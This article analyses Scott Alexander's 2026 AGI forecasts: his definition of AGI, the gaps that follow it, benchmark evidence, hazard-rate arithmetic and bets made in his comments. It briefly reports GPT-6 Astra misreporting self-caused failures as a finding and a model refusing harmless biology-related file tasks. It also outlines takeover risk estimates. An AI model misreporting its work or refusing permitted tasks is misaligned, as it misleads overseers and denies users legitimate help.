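# Scott Alexander's "My AI Opinions" and its probabilities for when AGI arrives

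## What did Scott Alexander publish in June 2026?

*My AI Opinions* is a list of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) that Scott Alexander published on the blog Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026. They cover when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, how fast it will then spread and improve, and how likely the result is to be a catastrophe. Alexander uses AGI to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, which are paid jobs that consist mainly of handling information, such as programming, accounting or law. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

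Alexander wrote the list after what he calls a minor spat with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI. He wanted his views in one place so that he could refer people to them when they asked. Readers had some reason to be unsure what he thought, because his name is also on *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which everything happens faster than he expects.

### Alexander and *AI 2027*

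Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. Both cover medicine, science, philosophy, politics and the future. The blog drew together much of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason more carefully and often worry about advanced AI. Readers hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has praised the blog.

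Alexander is not an AI researcher. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he had been thinking about the subject for ten to fifteen years, but that "right now, I just write about it". He explains other people's arguments clearly and judges them, which has made others want to argue with him. Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes a wager the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander that the economy will stay basically normal through February 2029. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepted that AI has real dangers but warned that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander, who had challenged Pinker to a public debate, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that Pinker's public writing on the topic was "dishonorable". A month later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026)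 criticised Alexander from the opposite side. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he objected at length to Alexander's case against campaigners who want AI companies to stop on their own, while noting that Alexander still supports a global pause. In the June post, Alexander places himself in roughly this middle position, more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety and more pessimistic than the public.

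*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a month-by-month scenario for the next few years of AI. As Alexander summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029, and they could move against humanity as early as 2030 if their goals conflict with those of humans.

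The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, produced the scenario. Kokotajlo was already known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post forecasting the next five years of AI. Alexander told Patel that it came out "almost exactly right", but Kokotajlo said in the same conversation that it had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong. The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. It now also maintains an interactive model of AI progress.

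Alexander's contribution to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* was mostly writing. He joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 to help with writing and publicity, when the scenario was still what he described to Patel as a "giant, giant spreadsheet", and he said he deserved no credit for the forecast itself. *AI 2027* credits him with rewriting the group's material in an engaging style and adds that "the fun parts of the story are his". He later helped with the group's blog. In *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, he listed his contributions, including a post on how quickly AI is moving on to longer tasks and another on why America should stay ahead of China. The group's staff page does not include him.

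In "My AI Opinions", Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, so his dates for AGI are not independent of the group's work. Where its members differ, he sides with Eli Lifland, one of its research leads, who expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. He also says that he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*, and that he had longer timelines than most of the team from the start.

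### The four parts of the post

The first part, "Timelines", begins with the date of AGI and goes on to four gaps that all start from that date:

- The *diffusion gap* lasts until AI actually does half of knowledge work jobs, as opposed to being able to do them.
- The *superhuman gap* lasts until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. A different AI may hold the lead in each field.
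- The *Bostromian superintelligence gap*, a name that alludes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lasts until an AI with its own labs and factories could advance technology by a century's worth in one year.
- The last gap runs to the *point of no return*, after which humans could not plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

"Safety" covers what the AIs that cross that point will want. Making an AI's goals match what its makers, or humanity, intend is called alignment. Alexander also estimates the chance of a warning shot, an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did. "Geopolitics" covers whether the United States and China might agree to pause AI development, and whether they should. It also includes his p(doom), slang for the probability he gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. "Other Outcomes"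 covers the rest, from mass unemployment and utopia to the possibility that the universe is a simulation.

In nearly every entry, Alexander defines an event, puts a number on it and usually gives a "basic argument" for the number, followed by arguments for a higher or lower one. For the diffusion gap, the basic argument is a comparison with the personal computer. AI's ability to organise its own adoption could make the gap shorter, and regulation could make it longer. Alexander invited readers to fill in their own numbers in a survey. The layout makes that easy, since a reader can accept a definition, reject the number and see which argument explains the disagreement.

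### What the percentages mean

A 25% chance of AGI by 2027 is a personal probability, a number for how strongly someone believes AGI will arrive by then. It isn't a measured frequency, because 2027 will happen only once. Betting gives the number a practical meaning. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten told Alexander that anyone who really believed the 25% should take a bet at 3:1 odds, risking $1,000 to gain $3,000. At those odds, a bettor who wins a quarter of the time breaks even, since one win covers three losses.

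By the same reasoning, about a quarter of the events to which a forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen. A single result is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. Alexander thought 2027 would probably end without AGI, so that outcome would be consistent with his forecast.

Some critics think such figures are falsely precise. Hollis Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". Alexander concedes part of this. He calls his estimate for the point of no return a "hand-wavey" attempt to multiply some of his other numbers, and he admits to rounding his p(doom) to 20% whether or not he allows for a pause, though he suspects the two figures differ by a few points. His estimates are precise enough to make the difference between 20% and 50% meaningful, but not a difference of two or three points. Readers can also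 check whether numbers are consistent with one another, which is harder to do with words like "likely".

Alexander's three AGI dates are percentiles of a single forecast. He gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 (the 25th percentile), a 50% chance by 2034 (the 50th percentile, or median), and a 75% chance by 2045 (the 75th percentile). The remaining 25% covers AGI arriving after 2045 or never.

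The mode is the single most likely value, which here is the year when AGI arrives in more of the hundred futures than in any other year. Alexander's "modal scenario" has AGI in 2031, three years before his median. The median is later because his early dates are close together while his late ones are spread over decades. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explained in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that unexpected events can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. A hardware breakthrough might save some time, but a war or a strict law could cause a much longer delay. A scenario without such shocks can therefore be more likely than any other single scenario and still reach AGI sooner than most possible futures would.

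*AI 2027* caused confusion on this point. Its title year was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode, and Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically all of them saw it as one of the most likely years. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

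### The forecasts

The table gives the figures in the order of the post's four parts. For the gaps, the years count from the arrival of AGI.

| Part | Forecast | Alexander's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AGI arrives | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2034; 75% by 2045 |
| | Diffusion gap | 25% under 3 years; 50% under 10 years; no 75% figure |
| | Superhuman gap | 25% under 1 year; 50% under 4 years; 75% under 10 years |
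| | Bostromian superintelligence gap | 25% under 2 years; 50% under 10 years; 75% under 50 years |
| | Gap between AGI and the point of no return | 25% under 3 years; 50% under 10 years; 75% under 50 years |
| Safety | The first AIs to cross the point of no return want to eliminate humanity, if companies pursue safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage | 50% |
| | The same, with companies' current safety efforts | 20% |
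| | If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, something else permanently curtails human potential | 30% |
| | A warning shot comes before the point of no return | 50% |
| | Difference in p(doom) between a very good alignment team with ample time and computing power and a mediocre, rushed one | 20 percentage points |
| Geopolitics | If the US sought a pause now, talks with China would produce a well-designed one | 15% |
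| | The US and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return | 40% |
| | p(doom), with or without allowing for a pause | 20% |
| | Time that a good pause could buy | 20 to 50 years |
| | Humanity destroys itself in some other way during a 30-year pause | 5% by bioweapons; 5% by nuclear weapons; 5% by social decline |
| Other outcomes | An AI-related underclass lasts more than a generation | 20% |
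| | The year 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it | 40% |
| | The year 2100 also looks like utopia to people today | 20% |
| | The singularity, the period of runaway technological change, is "intimately related" to the universe being a simulation | 66% |

Alexander gives no 75% figure for the diffusion gap because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. In his modal scenario, which includes some dates that the table does not, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, Bostromian superintelligence appears at about the same time, and the point of no return falls around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

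Several entries are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one thing if another has happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The 15% for talks with China is conditional on Washington wanting a pause, which Alexander calls "kind of a crazy hypothetical" under the Trump administration. The 30% for a lesser catastrophe applies only if the first AIs past the point of no return have left humanity alive, so readers cannot simply add it to the 20% above it.

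Alexander's timelines are also conditional. In a footnote to the heading of that part, he assumes "nothing catastrophic like a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research". He gives a well-designed pause a 40% chance of coming before the point of no return. His dates therefore describe how fast AI would advance without a pause or such a catastrophe. Dates that allowed for them would be later, but he does not give any. The assumption cannot apply to the whole post, because his 30% for a lesser catastrophe counts nuclear war among the ways the approach to superintelligence could go wrong.

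## What counts as AGI on his definition?

Alexander measures all four gaps from AGI, so a stricter or looser reading of "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" also moves most of his other dates. Readers of Astral Codex Ten soon found ambiguities in the definition. One offered to bet $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers by 2027, but first wanted to settle what knowledge work is, whether to count individual jobs or types of job, and what it means to "replace" a worker.

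### Occupations, workers or tasks

The 90% could be a share of occupations, workers or tasks. Suppose every office occupation consists of ten tasks, and AI can do nine of them as well as the people who hold the job. AGI would have arrived if the 90% is a share of tasks, but not if it is a share of occupations, because AI couldn't fully do any of these jobs while someone still had to do the tenth task.

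Counting workers gives a different answer from counting occupations because some occupations are much larger than others. For example, 100 knowledge workers might be spread across ten occupations, with 30 in the largest. If AI can do everything in the nine smaller occupations but only nine of the ten tasks in the largest, it can fully do 90% of the occupations but the jobs of only 70% of the workers.

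Alexander's wording favours whole jobs. He writes "jobs" and never "tasks", and his diffusion gap ends when AI actually does half of them. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained the definition as a test in which an AI replaces a person in a knowledge work job and has to equal or exceed that person's average performance. If it does so 90% of the time, it is AGI, which amounts to counting workers. An AI with gaps could still pass, since the commenter would fail it only if it couldn't use its other skills to make up for the easy tasks it got wrong. An AI that handled phone calls badly, for example, might still do the ten-task job by email. This is the most natural reading of Alexander's sentence, and a much harder standard than 90% of tasks.

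The definition also depends on which jobs count as knowledge work. Another commenter asked about plumbers, who need a lot of knowledge but also have to climb under a house, and psychiatrists, who do nothing physical but might be hard to replace with a machine that says the same things. If knowledge work means only jobs that require knowledge and nothing else, AI may automate them easily, but there may also be fewer of them than people think. Under this narrow definition, AGI would arrive sooner, but its arrival would be less important.

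### How good, how independent and how cheap

To be "intelligent enough" to count as AGI, an AI must overcome enough of its current weaknesses to hold down a job. In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says that AI is already smart enough in a certain sense, because it can answer quantum physics problems that demand a higher IQ than most knowledge work. But he thinks it falls short because it is confused, shows little initiative, has a poor grasp of its own situation and tends to hallucinate, or state false things as fact.

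Alexander doesn't say how well AI must do the work to count as AGI. The superhuman gap ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses, so AGI presumably requires only ordinary competence. Under the commenter's substitution test, AI must match the average performance of the people who hold the job now.

He also doesn't say whether the AI may have help. A tech lead in the comments described programming jobs that used to take about a week and now take a one-hour meeting to agree what the software should do, plus two hours of work by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, while a senior engineer supervises. The engineer is still doing part of the job. If supervised work counted, it would be hard to tell AGI from any very useful tool, so "do" should mean doing the job without a human to correct the results.

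Alexander's diffusion gap includes the time it takes to release AGI, get it past regulators and "onboard/train it for specific use cases". An AI could therefore qualify as AGI before its maker released it, and even if it still needed to learn how a particular firm works, as a new graduate would. Its ability to do a doctor's paperwork would also count even where the law reserved that work for doctors.

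The definition doesn't mention cost, so an AI that could do a lawyer's work for ten times the lawyer's fee would still be "intelligent enough". "Tokens are expensive," one commenter noted, referring to the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly noted that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Cost fits best in the diffusion gap, because a high price delays the use of an ability that already exists.

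### Does the last tenth matter most?

The first commenter to attack the 25% forecast argued that if AGI arrived in 2027, employment in knowledge fields should be collapsing by the end of that year. Others replied that this confuses AI's abilities with its use. Adoption is slow because contracts last for years, switching suppliers is risky, and a controlled demonstration is a long way from a system that a business can plug in. Adoption was uneven even among the commenters. The tech lead's job had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months, while a commenter at a state agency had seen no change.

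A better objection, raised by one commenter, is that if AI takes over 90% of what knowledge workers did last year, the remaining 10% probably includes some critical bottlenecks. That work would become far more valuable, so firms would hire more people to do it, and new problems would create new kinds of work. Calculation and data processing, for example, once took up much of office life, and now hardly anyone thinks of them as work. Another commenter pointed out that if AI does 90% of the work and total output grows tenfold, humans still do as much work as before. The first commenter concluded that only 100% is a meaningful threshold.

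This could well be right as a prediction about employment, but Alexander's definition concerns ability. An AI able to do 90% of jobs would be AGI even if everyone it displaced found better work. The objection is also strongest if the 90% refers to tasks, because a human would then have to stay in every job to do the remaining 10%. If it refers to whole jobs, AI must be able to do everything that matters in 90% of them. Bottlenecks could still arise between jobs. If AI could do all the analysis at a drug company but not run its clinical trials, the rest of the company would have to wait for them. That would limit how much AGI changes without making the AI any less able.

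Under this definition, AI could fall back below 90% without getting any worse if people keep moving into new jobs that it can't do, because those jobs would make up a growing share of the total. Fixing the list of jobs at a date, such as June 2026, would solve this, but Alexander doesn't do so.

### Other definitions, other dates

The AI Futures Project, to which Alexander mostly defers on timelines, uses a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the ten-task occupation from earlier is programming, giving up AI would make the company much slower at nine tasks, while laying off its engineers would leave the tenth undone. The company might keep the AI if it could manage without the tenth task, even though human engineers were still useful. An Automated Coder can therefore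 exist when AI still cannot fully replace one occupation, let alone 90% of them.

The research group AI Impacts uses two much more demanding definitions in its surveys of AI researchers. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both include physical work, so a machine that could replace every accountant but no plumber would meet neither definition. AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, a distinction Alexander also draws.

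| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Enough coding that an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers | Yes, through the company's choice |
| Alexander's AGI | 90% of knowledge work jobs | Not mentioned |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, including physical ones | Yes, AI must be cheaper |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, including physical ones | Yes, AI must be cheaper |

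In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined answers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The two dates should be similar, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The questions differed in wording, and the people asked about full automation had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Even so, changing how the survey asked about nearly the same event moved the date by decades. Alexander's median of 2034 and the survey's 2047 refer to events that differ more than the terms "AGI" and "high-level machine intelligence" suggest, since his AGI needs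 no robots and doesn't have to be cheap.

People in the industry use the term more loosely still. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard. He acknowledged that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. His assessment is therefore weak evidence that AGI in Alexander's sense is near.

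### How near is AI now?

In June, one commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought that Claude Fable already met Alexander's bar. Another replied, "It does not," saying that Fable seemed to refuse anything to do with biology, even converting a file from one format to another, and that it still got stuck in loops and wrote "meaningless nonsense", though less of it than Anthropic's Opus models. The refusals are weak evidence about intelligence, because a company can impose them on a model of any ability. The loops are better evidence that Fable falls short, because an employee who got stuck that way would not keep the job.

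Tests on real paid work offer firmer evidence than anecdotes. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one task, in which a police firearms coordinator writes a report for the chief on buying new rifles. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes another, in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and finds the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

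In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model equalled or beat the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval. Several generations of models have come out since, so AI can now do at least this well on such tasks. But GDPval gives the AI a clear request and most of the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague for the missing figures and revise the work after complaints. Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few of them. Their own test leaves out government and real estate for that reason. That makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but Alexander's 90% requires breadth, so GDPval's wide coverage suits it better.

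The same GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each AI's finished work with what a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if a client would accept its version as at least as good. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, music and web apps. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

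In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of these projects, roughly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. When the index launched in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. The testers gave the models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. Failed work could still look good at first. Asked to redesign a client's engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than earlier AIs had, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were unprofessional. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

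The index is probably harsher than Alexander's definition in one respect. It leans heavily towards visual and audio work, and the Center for AI Safety says that operating the software for such work is among the skills today's agents are weakest at. Most office workers never have to do tasks like modelling a ring. Newer models are better at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. The index is too lenient in another respect, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends on delivery, so it doesn't test whether an AI could keep a job for a year.

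Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, came closer to testing a job by trying to automate its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) described the first round, in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's work, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two models' work met, on average, 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee.

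Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a human had submitted it, so the 65% doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the tasks. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

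In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard. All of this evidence comes from a few tasks at one research organisation with high standards, so it reveals little about bookkeeping or insurance claims. The models also got only one attempt and no feedback, which is less than a new employee would get.

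AI in late 2026 is well short of AGI on the whole-job reading. How far short is harder to judge, because this standard doesn't count progress on individual tasks. If AI can do nine out of ten tasks in an occupation, the occupation doesn't count until AI can do the tenth. Hong and colleagues, for example, removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If AI can do nearly all the tasks in many occupations, the share of jobs it can do could stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

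## What do the three probabilities imply together?

Alexander's three dates divide his forecast into four outcomes that he considers equally likely: AGI arrives by the end of 2027, from 2028 to 2034, from 2035 to 2045, or after 2045 if ever. The period up to 2027 is much shorter than the others, so its chance of AGI per year must be much higher. Alexander doesn't work out these yearly chances himself. The calculations below use only his published figures, and they give his forecast an odd shape.

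### What "by 2027" means

By "by 2027", Alexander almost certainly means by the end of 2027, though the phrase could also mean before the year begins. When he proposed a bet in the comments about AI's effect on employment, he chose 31 December 2027 as the settlement date. A reader who thought the forecast "insane" also took him to be giving AGI about 18 months. Counting from the post's date on Astral Codex Ten, 11 June 2026, AGI has about 1.55 years to arrive on this reading, and less than seven months on the other.

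### The chance of AGI in each year

Alexander's figures give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI, only the other 75% remains possible, so the chance of AGI by 2034 becomes one in three (25/75) and the chance by 2045 becomes two in three (50/75). His median would move from 2034 to about 2039 without any change in his reasoning.

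The hazard rate is the chance per year that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. A 75% chance of no AGI over 1.55 years is equivalent to about an 83% chance of no AGI in each full year, since 0.83 to the power of 1.55 is about 0.75. The hazard rate is therefore about 17% per year. The same method gives the later rates in the table, assuming that the rate is constant within each period.

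| Period | Length | Futures without AGI, at start and end | Share of all 100 futures per year | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 to end of 2027 | 1.55 years | 100 to 75 | 16% | 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 7 years | 75 to 50 | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 11 years | 50 to 25 | 2.3% | 6.1% |

If "by 2027" meant before 2027 begins, the hazard rate for the rest of 2026 would be about 40% a year. The later rates would stay the same, because those periods would start a year earlier but last just as long.

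The hazard rate falls by two thirds at the start of 2028 and then hardly changes for 18 years. The chance that a technology arrives in the next year should normally rise as the technology gets closer, but the drop makes sense if Alexander is unsure whether current trends will hold and mean what they seem to mean. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he says that these trends would take AI past human-level performance "sometime around the early end" of his schedule. If 2027 passes without AGI, the trends have probably failed to hold or been misleading, so the chance of AGI arriving in the next year falls.

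Suppose, for example, that a third of the hundred futures are fast ones, in which AGI has a three in four chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that AGI has no chance of arriving by then in the rest. The overall chance is then 25%, the same as Alexander's. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, only one in nine of the remaining futures is a fast one, so the hazard rate drops sharply even though AI is still improving. Alexander also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028, which could lower the rate further.

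A more mundane explanation is that he chose round percentages and an approximate year. If he had put the 25% at the end of 2028, the early hazard rate would be 11%. With the 25% at the end of 2029, the rate would be about 8% both before that date and from then until 2034, with no sudden drop. Moving one date by two years removes most of the oddity, so it would be a mistake to treat the 17% as a careful estimate.

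By early December 2026, nearly a third of the 1.55 years from Alexander's forecast to the end of 2027 had passed without AGI. At a constant hazard rate, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would have fallen from 25% to about 18%. It would be higher if the rate is rising, or if AI has improved faster since June than Alexander expected.

### Is 2031 the most likely year?

Alexander's "modal scenario" has AGI in 2031, but his percentages fit poorly with 2031 being the most likely year. He gives a 25% chance to the rest of 2026 and 2027 combined, and another 25% to the seven years from 2028 to 2034, so the average chance per year is over four times higher in the first period. At least one of 2026 and 2027 must have 12.5% or more. To exceed that, 2031 would need more than half of the second 25%, leaving about 2% for each of the other six years. The forecast would then peak by 2027, stay low for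 three years, reach a higher peak in 2031 and drop again.

If "by 2027" meant before 2027 begins, 2031 could not be the peak. The rest of 2026 would contain 25 futures, while 2031 and six other years would together contain another 25.

A smooth forecast that peaked in 2031 would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 far below 25%. Forecasters often use a lognormal curve for waiting times because it rises to a single peak and then tails off slowly. A lognormal curve that starts in June 2026, peaks in mid-2031 and has its median at the end of 2034 gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Other curves would give different figures, but it is hard to draw one with a single peak in 2031 that gets close to 25%.

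Alexander knows the difference between a mode and a median. In *Links For February 2026* (2026), he wrote that the AI Futures Project's forecast for its Automated Coder had a mode of 2027–2028 and a median of 2029–2030, and complained that people "get confused and mad" when they hear both. He summarised the group's new forecast as AGI "most likely in the early 2030s", which may be where his 2031 comes from.

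On a charitable reading, his modal scenario is a typical story, and the most believable story as a whole doesn't have to put each event in its most likely year. He introduces it for readers who find the rest of the section "too probabilistic", and it runs from AGI through the automation of most jobs to superintelligence. Its 2031 date for AGI also fits the idea of two kinds of world, because 2031 could well be the most likely year in the 75 futures where AGI doesn't arrive by 2027.

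The 2031 date may also be left over from an earlier view. In a footnote to the June post, Alexander quotes himself as saying at the time of *AI 2027* that his median was in the later 2020s or early 2030s. In February 2026 he still put it in the "early 2030s", which fits 2031 better than 2034. As a single date for his forecast, 2034 is the safer choice because he states it as a probability and it fits his other two figures.

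### How much later would the dates be with a pause?

Alexander's AGI dates assume no pause, so allowing for one could only make them later. How much later depends on when the pause comes. He gives a 40% chance of a pause before the point of no return, but that point could be years after AGI, so some of those pauses would come too late to delay AGI.

Suppose 20 of the 40 came in time and delayed AGI until after 2045. If those 20 futures would otherwise have the same spread of dates as the rest, the chance of AGI by 2034 would fall from 50% to 40%, and the median would move to about 2039. If all 40 came in time, the chance by 2034 would be 30% and the median would be later than 2045.

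The real effect is probably smaller, because Alexander thinks pauses are more likely in futures where AI takes longer to arrive, so many of them would delay an AGI that was already going to be late. His 25% probability of AGI by 2027 would hardly change, because little time remains to negotiate a pause. But the difference still matters for betting on AGI by 2034, since such a bet would normally lose if a pause prevented it, which makes 50% too high a probability to bet on.

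### The bets in the comments

The commenter who offered Alexander 3:1 odds proposed a bet about whether knowledge-work employment would collapse by the end of 2027, not about AGI. When others objected that adoption takes time, the commenter replied that Alexander gives even odds of AI doing half of knowledge work within ten years of AGI, so employment should at least start to collapse in 2027 or 2028. Someone else calculated that losing half of all jobs in ten years means losing 5% a year, and asked whether the commenter would bet at 3:1 on a 5% fall by the end of 2027. This second person expected adoption to start slowly and thought a fall of about 10% by 2030 would be a more reasonable test.

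Alexander answered that he wasn't sure employment would collapse. He wrote that the economics is "weird" and that the market for programmers had barely changed even though AI was already writing more than 90% of code. He added that he would probably take another commenter's bet instead, because the odds were better. He proposed betting $10 against $10,000 that unemployment among college graduates, then 3%, would be above 20% on 31 December 2027.

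At 1000:1 odds, Alexander would come out ahead on average if the chance of such high unemployment was more than about 0.1%, so his willingness to bet is almost no evidence of whether he believes his 25%. The bet is a stronger test of the other side, who would have to be 99.9% sure. The commenter who had offered $1,000 against $1 that AI would not replace 90% of knowledge workers was also willing to bet on graduate unemployment, but at "weaker odds", because it was a weaker claim. Another objected that graduates who lost knowledge jobs might take other work and so not be counted as unemployed.

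One commenter in the same exchange joked that if AI did take everyone's jobs, the $1,000 in winnings might be worth less than ten bottlecaps. People who expect money to matter less after AGI have a reason to refuse such a bet even at odds they consider fair, because they would be paid only in the futures where they had least use for the money. Refusing is therefore only weak evidence that someone doesn't believe the forecast.

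One commenter multiplied together Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and his 25% chance of a diffusion gap of under three years, which gives about a 6% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030. The multiplication is correct only if the two events are independent, meaning that an early AGI is as likely as a late one to spread quickly. They may well not be. AI that improved fast enough to reach AGI by 2027 might soon be good at organising its own adoption, which would raise the figure. But firms and regulators would have had less time to prepare, which would lower it.

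Even if the two are independent, one in 16 is too low, because it leaves out other ways to reach the same result. AGI could arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half years to spread, or arrive in 2028 and take only two. Including these raises the probability to about 9%, assuming constant hazard rates between Alexander's figures. At that probability, he could believe everything in his post and still sensibly turn down a 3:1 bet on mass job losses by 2030.

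### Freddie deBoer's wager

In February 2026, Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, had offered Alexander a more elaborate wager. He proposed to stake $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" within three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, American unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and GDP must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level. Employment in professional and business services must not have fallen by more than 35%, and no official occupational category may have lost half its jobs.

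DeBoer chose economic statistics because, unlike "AGI", they are hard to redefine later. Many people thought his limits were absurdly generous. In a reply under Kling's post, he defended the 18% unemployment limit by noting that unemployment had reached 15% only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set limits that some other catastrophe wouldn't breach. Kling thought the condition on occupational categories was rash, because deBoer could lose the bet if one small category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Kling gave him about a 60% chance of winning over three years, but expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six or eight years.

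Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, also gave deBoer a 61% chance. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, they bet on each condition separately. They gave the condition on occupational categories a 71% chance of holding, and the others between 78% and 92%. If the 17 conditions were independent, the chance of all of them holding would be about 8%. Even if they aren't independent, that chance can't be higher than 71%, the chance of the least likely condition. The traders' 61% is close to that maximum, so they evidently expected the conditions to hold or fail together, as would happen if one large shock were the main danger.

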